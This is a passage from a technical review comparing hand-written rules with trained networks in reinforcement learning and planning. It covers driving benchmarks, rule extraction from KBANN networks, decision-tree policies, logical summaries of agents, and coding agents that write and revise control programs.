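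Some learned planners have since caught up on ordinary scenes. *MDG* (2025) reports a network that comes close to PDM-Closed without any hand-written scoring. *GRID-Planner* (October 2026) reached 82.6 on Val14 with reacting traffic, about ten points behind the rules. In a comparison in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), GIGAFLOW, a network that learned by driving against copies of itself, scored 93.8 and PDM-Closed scored 92.1. GIGAFLOW had never seen nuPlan data, so its result is a strong counterexample to the idea that networks do not transfer. Its training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and deliberately varied how the drivers behaved.

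The evidence on rare scenes is unclear. Le Large and colleagues give Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, an interPlan score of 24.7, while *G2DP* (2026) gives it 52.9, so scores from different papers are evidently not comparable. Within Le Large and colleagues' comparison, the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 41.2 and the best purely learned planner scored 37.0. *RAD-LAD* (2026) attributes some of PDM-Closed's failures to its fixed route, and reports much better results from a rule-based planner that can choose a new route.

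The behaviour of the other cars affects the ranking as well. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-based traffic with learned traffic, the learned planners' scores improved, while those of the rule-based planners followed a different trend. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested this more thoroughly. They compared PDM-Closed with a PPO network trained against copies of itself, using eight kinds of traffic and two sets of 1,000 scenes. The results for four kinds of traffic were as follows:

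| Scenes | Other cars | PDM-Closed | PPO | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Intelligent Driver Model | 24 | 45 | 57 |
| Interactive | Copies of the PPO network | 29 | 59 | 74 |
| Interactive | Aggressive drivers | 21 | 46 | 53 |
| Interactive | Cautious drivers | 8 | 40 | 39 |
| Random | Intelligent Driver Model | 64 | 58 | 69 |
| Random | Copies of the PPO network | 67 | 65 | 75 |
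| Random | Aggressive drivers | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| Random | Cautious drivers | 48 | 52 | 55 |

PPO did much better in scenes that require negotiation with other drivers, but it had adapted to its training partners. It rarely collided with copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. PDM-Closed had no training partners, yet its score in interactive scenes fell by two thirds when cautious drivers replaced those following the Intelligent Driver Model. These drivers yield and block the road, and PDM-Closed cannot negotiate with them.

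The combined planner uses PDM-Closed by default. If all 15 of its plans score zero, the PPO network proposes actions, and the planner simulates and scores these before choosing one. This gave the best result in 15 of the 16 combinations of scenes and traffic. Le Large and colleagues found a similar benefit when PDM-Closed and a learned planner each proposed a plan at every moment and their system chose the better one. The system scored 54.1 on interPlan, against 44.1 for the better of the two planners alone. At accident sites, where each planner alone scored zero, the combination scored 29.8.

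### When rules transfer

A rule transfers to a new setting when the causal relationship it relies on still holds there and its inputs still mean what its author took them to mean. Marra and colleagues likewise expect the benefits of built-in knowledge to depend on whether that knowledge is valid in the new setting.

The autoscaling rule works across many traffic patterns because too little computing capacity slows a service down in all of them. Keeping a safe distance prevents collisions with almost any driver. But PDM-Closed also waits behind stationary vehicles, which makes sense in a queue that will eventually move but not behind a wreck. Following the right-hand wall leads out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, but can fail if some walls are detached.

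The meaning of an input can change even when the rule itself remains correct. If engineers altered a service so that it spent most of its time waiting for a database, its processor load could stay low while its responses became slow. The autoscaling rule would then not add copies. Programs can also fail when only the format of their observations changes.

Rules carry an additional risk when their inputs come from a neural network. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If the system learns only from the decisions to stop or go, it may classify pedestrians as red lights, since the correct decision is the same for both. The error stays hidden until someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians. The vehicle would then fail to stop for pedestrians even though its new rules are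 correct.

Networks transfer under the same conditions as written rules. The simple Karel network worked on large grids because its inputs kept their meaning and its strategy did not depend on size. Written rules have the advantage that a person can read them and ask in advance whether both conditions will hold, much as a readable decision tree can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal.

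### Networks that started from rules

A network trained to copy a rule policy is not automatically as robust as that policy. In the racing experiments, Verma and colleagues' programs imitated the networks' driving on the training tracks but behaved very differently from the networks on new ones. Two policies can act alike in familiar states and differ elsewhere because the form of each policy determines how it generalises to new states. The same should apply when a network imitates a program.

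A network translated directly from rules should keep more of their robustness at first, but further training can make it forget behaviour that the training environment no longer requires and that may be needed again after a shift. Training in varied conditions, however, could make the network more robust than the rules, as GIGAFLOW's results suggest.

The driving results do not show how starting a network from expert rules affects its behaviour under distribution shift, because the combined planners run the rules alongside the network instead of using them as its starting point. The results do support keeping the rules running and letting a learned planner take over in situations the rules do not cover.

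A direct test would be fairly easy to run in the grid task. An experimenter could compare the expert rules, a clone of them, the same clone after reinforcement learning, and a network trained from scratch to the same success rate. The experimenter would then test each one, without further training, on a ball in front of the door, a slippery floor and altered observation codes. If the clone did as badly as the network trained from scratch even before reinforcement learning, imitation would have failed to pass on the rules' robustness. If the clone did well at first but badly after reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning would have removed that robustness.

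## Whether a trained agent can still be read and checked

Tests under changed conditions find only the faults that someone thought to test for. A person can also find faults by reading the expert rules. Rules are readable if a person can work out from them what the agent will do in a given situation. They are traceable if a person who changes one rule can tell which situations the change affects. They are provable if someone can show that a statement about the agent holds in every situation without testing each one.

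The five rules for the grid task have all three properties. If the expert adds a rule about moving a ball away from the door, the agent behaves as before wherever there is no ball. The proof that the agent never enters lava is also short. The agent can enter a tile only by stepping forward, and the last rule forbids this when the tile ahead is lava. Training can remove all three properties, even if the agent still roughly follows the rules.

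### How a rule comes to hold by degrees

KBANN's translation of rules into weights might give the agent a unit for toggling the door it is facing, which should be active if the door is locked and the agent holds the key. Both conditions start with a weight of 4, the bias is 6, and an extra input for "box in view" has a weight of about zero. After a few updates, the weights might be 3.1 for the lock, 5.2 for the key and 0.9 for the box, with a bias of 5.5.

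| Door locked | Holding key | Box in view | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| yes | no | no | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| no | yes | no | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The unit responds slightly better than before in the case its author described. But it is now nearly half active when the door is already open, and more than half active if the box is also in view. Someone who still reads it as "locked and holding the key" will mispredict the agent's behaviour.

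Lowering the weight for the key would reduce the false activations, but it would also weaken the response to a locked door, so the change no longer affects only one case. The proof about lava also fails. If training raises the probability of stepping into lava from zero to 2 per cent, an agent that faces lava ten times has an 18 per cent chance of stepping into it at least once. A shield could still prevent this because it doesn't require a readable policy.

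### Getting rules back out of a KBANN network

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a method for turning a trained KBANN network back into rules. The obvious approach is to list every combination of inputs that activates a unit, but 20 inputs already have about a million combinations. Their method, NofM, looks for rules of the form "if N of these M conditions hold":

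1. Group the links into each unit by similar weight, and give every link in a group the group's average.
2. Remove the groups that do not affect whether the unit becomes active.
3. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases.
4. Write each unit as a rule, and replace the weights with a count where possible.

In their example, a unit has three links with weights near 6.1, four with weights near 1.1, and a bias of 10.9. Two strong links add up to 12.2, which is enough to activate the unit. One strong link and all four weak ones reach only 10.5, so the weak links never matter. The rule becomes "if 2 of A, C and F are true".

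Towell and Shavlik tested NofM on the same promoter and splice-junction problems as KBANN. On new examples, the extracted rules made no more errors than the networks they came from. In earlier tests the rules had done better than the networks, probably because averaging the weights removed some overfitting, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers had improved the networks' training. Their later article, *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), also reports that the rules closely reproduce the networks' accuracy.

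Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different decisions. If each is right 95 per cent of the time, they can disagree on up to 10 per cent of the examples.

The extracted promoter rules are also harder to read than the originals. One of them adds 4 points for each matching letter in one stretch of DNA and 1.5 or 0.5 for matches with two other patterns, then subtracts 1.5 for each match with a fourth. The rule holds if the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik call the result "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network's 3,000 links. The extracted rules did show that the network had learned to ignore a large part of the original theory. A method that revises rules directly dropped the same part, so the fault probably lay in the theory.

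NofM assumes that training does not change what each unit stands for, and that each unit is almost fully on or off. Towell and Shavlik found that both assumptions held in their trained networks. Networks that start from random weights do not meet them, so starting from rules makes a trained network easier to inspect. Towell and Shavlik's networks were classifiers, though, and reinforcement learning may change the units more.

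### Turning soft trees into hard ones

A ProLoNet is a soft decision tree, whose checks can be partly true. To make such a tree readable, designers convert it into an ordinary decision tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) explains that each check keeps only the feature with the largest weight and becomes a strict yes or no.

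Dropping a condition during conversion can change the policy completely. Suppose a trained check has a weight of 0.6 for holding the key, a weight of 0.5 for a locked door, and a threshold of 0.8. When both conditions hold, the total is 1.1, so the check is more true than false. If the conversion keeps only the key, the total never exceeds 0.6, so the check is always false and the agent would never toggle the door.

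Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured how much performance soft trees lose when converted to hard trees. They trained the soft trees for a million steps before converting them. They also tested their own method, SYMPOL, which trains a hard tree from the start. The scores are total rewards on five of their tasks, averaged over five training runs with five test attempts each. Acrobot is a two-part arm that has to swing its tip upwards, and pendulum is a similar task with a single rod.

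| Task | Soft tree | Same tree, converted | SYMPOL | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |
| *Door Key* | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The converted trees had only 16.5 nodes on average, so they were easy to read, but the policies they represented were bad.

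Some methods avoid this loss by changing the tree less. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) makes the soft checks very sharp, then "freezes" them with all their features. The frozen tree behaves much like the soft one, but each check still compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) trains each check to rely mainly on a few inputs and leaves the tree soft, so people inspect the same policy that the agent runs.

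### SYMPOL and the wrong task

SYMPOL's tree always consists of hard checks on single features. These checks normally prevent gradient-based training, because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the output. SYMPOL uses the hard checks to choose actions, but computes its updates as if the rounding step that makes them hard were absent. The critic is an ordinary neural network, since nobody needs to read it after training.

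The trees averaged about 50 nodes. They did about as well as a network on most tasks, but a small tree can perform much worse, as it did on lunar lander. Training is also less stable, because changing the check at the top of the tree can send many states down a different branch. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more and more experience between updates as training proceeds.

Marton and colleagues' case study uses *Dist Shift*, a small grid world with lava, in which the goal is always in the top right corner during training. The SYMPOL agent solved it consistently. But when they read the tree, they saw that the agent had only learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty tile on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had not learned to look for the goal or to find a way around the lava.

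When the goal and the lava were moved to random positions, the SYMPOL agent got stuck, as reading its tree had suggested. Agents with unreadable policies failed in the same way. After retraining with random positions, SYMPOL solved the task, and its new tree included checks for the goal.

This is good evidence that reading a policy can reveal a fault before any test does. However, *Dist Shift* is designed to expose this kind of fault, so the researchers knew what to look for. They might have missed it if the tree's inputs had been obscure or if they had not suspected a fault. The agent also started from random weights, so the experiment does not show whether an agent that starts from readable rules stays readable.

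### Describing a trained agent with logical rules

Another approach leaves the trained network unchanged and describes its observed behaviour. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) record which action an agent takes in each state and search for the shortest set of logical rules that fits those records. In one experiment, two agents fetch requested shelves in a simulated warehouse. A typical rule is to go forward if the agent is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

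Their "activation rate" measures how well the rules fit. For a given action, it is

times the agent took the action and the rules implied it ÷ times the agent took the action

For the complete rule sets, the rate rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end. So the rules left most of the agents' choices unexplained, although Veronese and colleagues describe the rules as human-readable and apparently meaningful. The measure is also lenient in one respect, because rules that implied every action in every state would score 100 per cent.

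The rules for loading a shelf fitted best. Loading has one clear purpose, whereas an agent can replace a right turn with three left turns. When Veronese and colleagues applied the same rules to agents in larger warehouses, the rates generally fell, but the loading rules still fitted well.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, goes further and turns the description into a program that can replace the network. He trained PPO agents on an eight-by-eight *Door Key* grid and wrote rules in the logic language Prolog that imitate them. One of the resulting lists, in plain words, is this, where the agent obeys the first rule that applies:

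1. If there is a path to the goal, follow it.
2. If facing the key, pick it up.
3. If facing the door and holding the key, toggle the door.
4. If facing the door, toggle it.
5. Go to the key.
6. Go to the door.
7. If the tile ahead is blocked, turn right.
8. Otherwise, toggle.

An expert could have written most of this list. Reading it also reveals an apparent fault. Rule 4 makes rule 3 redundant and applies even when the agent doesn't have the key, so an agent that starts facing the locked door would toggle it until time ran out.

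In a smaller key-and-door task, the language model Claude found a similar fault in three such programs: the rule for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent without the key got stuck there. Claude wrote four corrections. Because this task has only 16,944 reachable states, Garrido-Merchán could calculate exactly how each correction changed the expected return. All four raised it, and all three programs became optimal. The example shows that a fault can be traced to a particular rule and corrected, although the exact calculation requires a complete model of the environment.

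### Why a faithful summary can mislead

Fidelity is the share of states in which a summary chooses the same action as the agent. On the *Door Key* training grid, the Prolog rules had a fidelity of 0.907. Decision trees that used similar relations, such as the direction to the key, reached about 0.987. Garrido-Merchán also built trees from absolute coordinates and ran all the summaries on new grid sizes.

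| Policy | Median size | Return on 8×8 (training) | Return on 6×6 | Return on 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 12,038 parameters | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules | 9 rules | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.988 |
| Tree with relations | 17 leaves | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| Tree with coordinates | 359 leaves | 0.612 | 0 | 0 |

The less faithful rules transferred as well as the more faithful trees. To see why fidelity says so little, consider the exact difference in return between the agent and its summary:

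J(agent) − J(summary) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) × A(s)

The sum covers the states in which the agent and the summary choose different actions. The weight d(s) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s, and A(s) is what the summary would gain by taking the agent's action there once. Suppose that γ = 0.99, so that 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and that the two disagree 1 per cent of the time. Fidelity is then 99 per cent, whichever states they disagree in. If the summary turns around to the left and the agent to the right, A is zero and the disagreement makes no difference to the return. If the summary steps into lava and A is 0.5, the summary's return is lower than the agent's by 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5.

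Rules that closely match a network's decisions can still perform poorly, even in familiar conditions. On cart pole, a list of nine rules agreed with the network on about 90 per cent of states but scored about 210, compared with the network's 490, because its errors accumulated while it balanced the pole.

The summary may fail in new conditions because the weight d(s) is zero for any state the agent never visits in training, so the summary can be wrong about that state without any loss of fidelity or return. For example, if the door is always in column five during training, "go to column five" and "go to the door" are equally faithful summaries. In a larger grid where the door is elsewhere, at most one of them still describes the agent, and it is impossible to tell which from the training records.

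Running the summary in place of the network removes this uncertainty about what the agent will do, because the policy people read is then the one that acts. That policy may still act badly in new conditions, but people can look for the reasons in advance.

### Are large rule sets readable?

A common objection is that a long list of rules is no easier to understand than a network, and Garrido-Merchán's results partly support this. When he divided each input into 12 intervals instead of 2, the number of rules rose from 9 to about 120 on cart pole and from 20 to about 300 on lunar lander. The longer lunar lander list still matched its network on only about 78 per cent of states.

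Part of the problem is that a network can change its action along a slanted boundary, such as "position plus speed is above 1", while each condition in these rules tests only one number. If each of d inputs is divided into B intervals, the number of cells along such a boundary grows in proportion to B^(d−1). For B = 12, B^(d−1) is 1,728 with four inputs and about 36 million with eight. This is a worst case, and the actual lists were far shorter.

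*Door Key* suggests that the vocabulary can matter more than the amount of knowledge. On the same task, nine rules about paths and objects did better than hundreds of leaves about coordinates. But the nine rules rely on a path-finding routine and on code that recognises keys and doors, which somebody also has to check. In the smaller key-and-door task, this supporting code was 133 lines long.

Length also harms readability more than it harms editing or checking. Marton and colleagues say that VIPER, a method that copies a network into a decision tree, produces 1,000-node trees meant for systematic verification rather than reading. Changing one leaf of such a tree still affects only the states that lead to it, and a computer can check every branch for a forbidden action. The tree may therefore be good enough to prove that the agent never steps into lava, but a person reading it would be much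 less likely to notice that the agent is only following a wall.

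## Revising the rules instead of training a network

A readable program is easy to edit, so an agent can adapt without a network. After each test, a person or a language model revises the rules, for example by adding a condition, replacing an action or changing a threshold. If the grid agent gets stuck behind a ball, the edit may be a single new rule.

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, using a formula to compute each step from the error. No such formula exists for edits to a rule, such as replacing "the door is locked" with "the door is open", so somebody has to guess which edit will help and then test it. But the guess can draw on an understanding of the task, and one good edit can correct a fault that a learner would need thousands of attempts to fix. The two approaches can also overlap, as in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model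 Checking* (2026), where a language model writes and repairs a network's weights directly.

Researchers automated rule editing long before language models could do it. *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (Mooney and Shavlik, 2021) reviews systems, most from the 1990s, that fitted an expert's rules to labelled examples. They removed conditions from rules that were too strict, added conditions to rules that were too broad, and deleted or created whole rules. RTLS flattened layered rules into one list of alternatives, revised the list and translated the changes back into the layered rules. EITHER used logical reasoning to find gaps in the rules and a rule learner to repair them. Its successor, NEITHER, also handled rules of the form "if M of these N conditions hold". FORTE revised rules about relations between objects and could debug students' simple Prolog programs. KBANN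 started from similar rules, but its training turned their yes-or-no logic into weighted sums.

### A coding agent that reads the simulator

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, had a coding agent do the editing. A coding agent is a language model that can read files and write and run programs, in this case OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra. It worked as follows:

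1. Read the environment's source code, which specifies what each action does and what earns a reward.
2. Write a control program.
3. Test it for a few dozen attempts, then examine the scores and recordings.
4. Revise the program, and extend the test to 100 attempts if the new version looks better.
5. Submit the version that did best over 100 attempts.

The agent could not train networks and had at most 1,600 attempts per task. The finished program runs without the language model and receives the same observations as the trained agents in the comparison.

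The 16 tasks included StarCraft battles, team coordination, Minigrid puzzles, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. The programs beat the model-free learners, which do not build a model of the environment, on 15 tasks. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, where the programs won 85 per cent of the time and the model-free learner QMIX won 95 per cent. Learners that build a model beat the programs on four tasks, including both walking tasks.

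The next table gives the number of interactions that each method needed to reach a fixed target on five of the tasks.

| Task | Model-free learner | Model-based learner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Door Key*, 8×8 | never | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| *Four Rooms* | never | 3,100,000 | 3,651 |
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |
| Lunar lander, no wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
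| Two-legged walker | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

On *Door Key*, the model-based learner was DreamerV3, which trains inside a model it has learned of the environment. The coding agent's 1,789 steps include a full test of 100 attempts, so the test attempts averaged fewer than 18 steps each. Most of the total may have gone into confirming that a program already worked. The learners' counts leave out tests, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the coding agent. However, the model-free baseline, a DQN agent, was weak. It failed to reach the target in 10 million steps, whereas Garrido-Merchán's PPO agents solved a *Door Key* grid of the same size. On the two-legged walker, the coding agent needed only 16 per cent fewer steps than PPO.

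The walker also shows that a small edit can help. In early tests it fell because its torso moved ahead of its supporting foot. The coding agent lowered a forward-speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules. In the attempt that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, the walker then stayed upright until time ran out.

The StarCraft programs coordinate several units without communication. In one program, a Stalker, a ranged unit, retreats when an enemy Zealot comes within a distance of 2.8, or 5.7 if the Stalker has just fired. Each allied Zealot ranks the visible enemy Stalkers by the same formula, based on distance, health and shields, so several Zealots tend to attack the same target.

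### With and without the source code

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks with a coding agent that received the task description and could run tests, but could not read the simulator's source code. Access to the code raised the average score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. The largest gain was on the two-legged walker, which scored 236 without the code and 296 with it. Without the code, the programs still beat the model-free learners in the same 15 tasks, so reading the code explains little of their advantage over those learners.

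The source code mattered much more when the agent could not test its programs. In one experiment, the agent had only recordings of a robot arm doing chores in a simulated kitchen. On the set of recordings with few complete successes, access to the code raised the share of attempts that finished all four chores from 3 to 92 per cent. The recorded rewards showed that the arm had finished a chore, but not which one. The code defines when each object counts as in place, so the agent could label the recordings correctly.

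In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) found a moderate benefit on 28 simulated robot tasks, even though their agents could run tests. Average success rose from 74 to 84 per cent for Claude Code with the model Opus 5, and from 86 to 95 per cent for Codex with GPT-6 Astra. In a sorting task, programs written without the code assigned blocks to bins by their order in the input, which worked with four blocks but failed every time with twenty.

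In Zhang and colleagues' study, the coding agent fell furthest behind the best baseline on recordings of simulated walking and running robots. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert one scores 100, its programs averaged 59.9 across nine sets of recordings, compared with 80.6 for conservative Q-learning. On recordings of a simulated hand, they averaged 17.4, half of behaviour cloning's 34.8.

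Some of these programs were hardly rules. One for a hopping robot predicted each action from 48,000 recorded examples. For a walking robot, the agent chose a version that was better at imitating actions followed by high rewards. This version scored 3.7 and moved backwards in at least 67 of 100 attempts. Like a behaviour-cloned network, it could match the recorded actions fairly well and still fail once its own mistakes led it to states outside the recorded data.

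### When the field of view changes

Zhang and colleagues also changed what the agent can see. They ran the finished programs unchanged, then allowed the coding agent one revision. It received the old program, the source code and a description of the new conditions, but could not run the environment or the program. The figures are success or win rates in per cent. A StarCraft unit can normally see up to a distance of 9 units.

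| Task | New field of view | Before the change | Same program after it | After one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Door Key* | 5×5 tiles | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| *Door Key* | whole grid | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| *Four Rooms* | 5×5 tiles | 100 | 1.0 | 98.7 |
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 5 units | 100 | 93.3 | 96.3 |
| Mixed armies, eight against nine | 5 units | 100 | 5.7 | 34.0 |
| Eight marines against nine | 5 units | 85.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
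| Eight marines against nine | 15 units | 85.3 | 97.7 | 71.3 |

In Minigrid, the program receives its view as a single list of numbers. A five-by-five view covers 25 tiles instead of 49, so the list is shorter, and a program that looks up "the tile ahead" at a fixed position in the list reads the wrong number. The whole-grid view also replaces positions relative to the agent with positions on a fixed map. The old strategy was still sound, but the program misread its input. The coding agent needed no further interaction because it could work out the new format from the source code. An ordinary network with a fixed number of inputs could not run on the shorter list.

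In StarCraft the format stayed the same, but the units had less information. Marines can shoot enemies up to a distance of 6, but with the shorter sight they see only to 5. The published marine program considers only visible enemies, so it would ignore one at 5.5 even though its permitted actions include shooting that enemy. It also predicts each teammate's target from the positions it can see. QMIX won about 95 per cent of these battles with the same short sight, so the task was still feasible.

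With the longer sight, the unaltered marine program did better than before, and the revision made it worse. A short test would have revealed this, but the experiment did not allow testing, which makes it a hard trial of how well a language model can reason about code. In practice, a designer would test the revision before using it.

Results were equally mixed when the size of the armies changed. The program for eight marines against nine could not run with other numbers of units. After one untested revision, it won 94 per cent of battles of ten against eleven, 14 per cent of five against six, and none of 27 against 30.

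### PolicySmith

Computer systems also use hand-written rules, which engineers have to keep adjusting as hardware and workloads change. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, which automates this work. The designer writes a template that specifies a rule's inputs and what its code may contain. A language model generates candidate programs, a checker returns error messages for invalid ones, and an evaluator scores the rest. The best candidates serve as examples for the next round.

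One application is web caching. A cache stores copies of requested items, and when it is full it has to decide which one to delete. PolicySmith writes a function that scores each item, and the cache deletes the item with the lowest score. One of the resulting functions begins with

score = 20 × number of requests − time since last request / 300 − size / 500

An item requested five times, most recently 3,000 time units ago, with a size of 10,000 bytes scores 100 − 10 − 20 = 70. Later lines adjust the score, for example if the cache has recently deleted the same item. The formula is easy to read, but it doesn't show why the divisor is 300.

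Each search generated 500 candidates and scored them on a single recording of real requests. In all eight searches, the winner matched or beat 14 established rules on that recording, partly because the search had selected it for its score there. The function above also beat every established rule on 48 per cent of the recordings in its collection, which is better evidence. But GDSF, a human-designed rule published in 1998, had the best average in both collections, so the paper's title is premature. The eight searches cost about seven dollars in total in model fees.

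The other application is congestion control, which decides how much data a computer sends before waiting for confirmation. This code runs in the core of the Linux operating system, where a bug can crash the machine, so a verifier inspects every program before it runs. Of 100 candidate programs, 63 passed on the first attempt and another 19 passed after the language model received the error messages. The programs that ran used between 23 and 98 per cent of a simulated connection's capacity. Dwivedula and colleagues did not compare them with existing algorithms, so the result shows only that a language model can write acceptable code for this setting.

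When conditions change, PolicySmith can search for a new rule while the old one stays in use. However, it needs a separate monitor to detect the change, and it does not include one.

### Edits that make things worse

A revised program can lose performance just as a warm-started network can. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise a program after every attempt at an Atari game. In 28 per cent of attempts, the score fell by more than a quarter from the previous attempt. To deal with this, they kept a copy of the best program so far. Designers can also keep a copy of the best network, but with programs they can compare two versions line by line to see what caused the drop.

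Ahmed and colleagues used *Flappy Bird*, a game where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, to separate the effect of changing a program's constants from that of changing its structure. They altered the game's physics in eight ways. Where a program failed, they kept its structure and used an automatic search to refit its constants. This was enough for several of the physics changes, but reversed gravity required different rules.

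Designers can also check each new version for forbidden behaviour. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applied such checks to hot steel rolling, in which a mill presses a heated slab thinner over several passes. A language model wrote 174 control programs, and an automatic prover showed that none would ever roll the steel too thin, exceed the permitted reduction per pass or request a negative reduction. The best program scored 55.5 in the simulator, compared with 41.0 for three simple hand-written rules.

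Yet the best program got stuck in 5 of 42 unfamiliar cases and finished 37, three fewer than the hand-written rules. In one case, the steel was 5.400015 mm thick and the target was 2 mm. The rule for the final pass did not apply because the remaining 3.400015 mm exceeded the permitted reduction of 3.4 mm, so the program requested a 0.5 mm pass instead. The simulated mill ignores passes below 1 mm, so the same situation repeated until time ran out. The program never broke a safety rule, but the prover had not been set up to check that it would make progress. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more line in the specification would have revealed the fault.

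An earlier version of the checker "proved" another property for 63 programs because it used outdated values for code it could not translate.

### Who supplies the knowledge

When a language model writes the rules, people still supply much of the knowledge. Siboni and colleagues included facts about steel metallurgy in their instructions. In *Code to Control*, a *Pong* program's score rose from −8 to +18 after the model changed it to aim the paddle at the ball's predicted position instead of its current one. The instructions had already advised the model to act on where things are going.

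The source code can contain an expert's rules too. The public code for the two-legged walker includes a short, hand-written demonstration controller with a forward-speed threshold of 0.29. Zhang and colleagues' agent lowered this threshold to 0.22, so it probably started from that controller and improved it. If so, 529,773 is the number of steps it took to repair expert rules, not to invent them.

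Language models may also remember the benchmarks. Minigrid and the StarCraft battles have been public for years, along with many solutions. Withholding the source code does not remove what a model learned about it in training, so the comparison with and without the code probably understates how much knowing the simulator helps. Merler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out earlier exposure, but they argue that their agents did more than recall solutions, because the logs show extensive testing and revision, and some of the strategies do not appear in earlier work on those benchmarks. In one task meant to require sweeping cubes into a drawer, the best program picked them up instead. A stronger test would use environments invented after the model's training ended.

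A language model's general knowledge from training is useful even in a new environment. One of Merler and colleagues' agents wrote a geometric model of a robot arm from memory, then corrected it with a few measurements, which reduced the average error from 38.9 to 1.8 mm. A network that starts from random weights has no such knowledge, so counting only interactions leaves out most of what the language model contributes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that model fees were low, at about $1 per Minigrid task and $14 per landing or walking task.

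### Where trained networks still do better

Precise continuous movement remains difficult for programs. The half-cheetah program in *Code to Control* scored about 3,960, while the networks in Wexler and colleagues' experiments exceeded 10,000 on the task of the same name. Two other walking programs covered only 1.5 and 3.1 metres in 1,000 steps, because those tasks also reward the robot for staying upright.

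The Atari programs also depended on lists of objects instead of pixels, so a camera-based robot would still need a trained network to recognise objects. With 20 million training steps, PPO overtook the programs in three of the six Atari games.

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write complete policies for 16 one-player text games. The policies averaged 0.870. GPT-5.2, a much larger model that chose every move itself, averaged 0.844 with extended reasoning and 0.635 without it. Lou and colleagues did not have the small model write complete policies for two-player games, which add another difficulty because good play often requires searching through an opponent's possible replies.

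Editing a program is therefore worth trying before training a network when the task has a fast simulator, named inputs and a strategy that somebody could explain in words. If the program stops improving, it can still serve as a network's starting policy, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, though the network would face the same risk of collapse as the copying agents in Kadkol and Wong's experiment.
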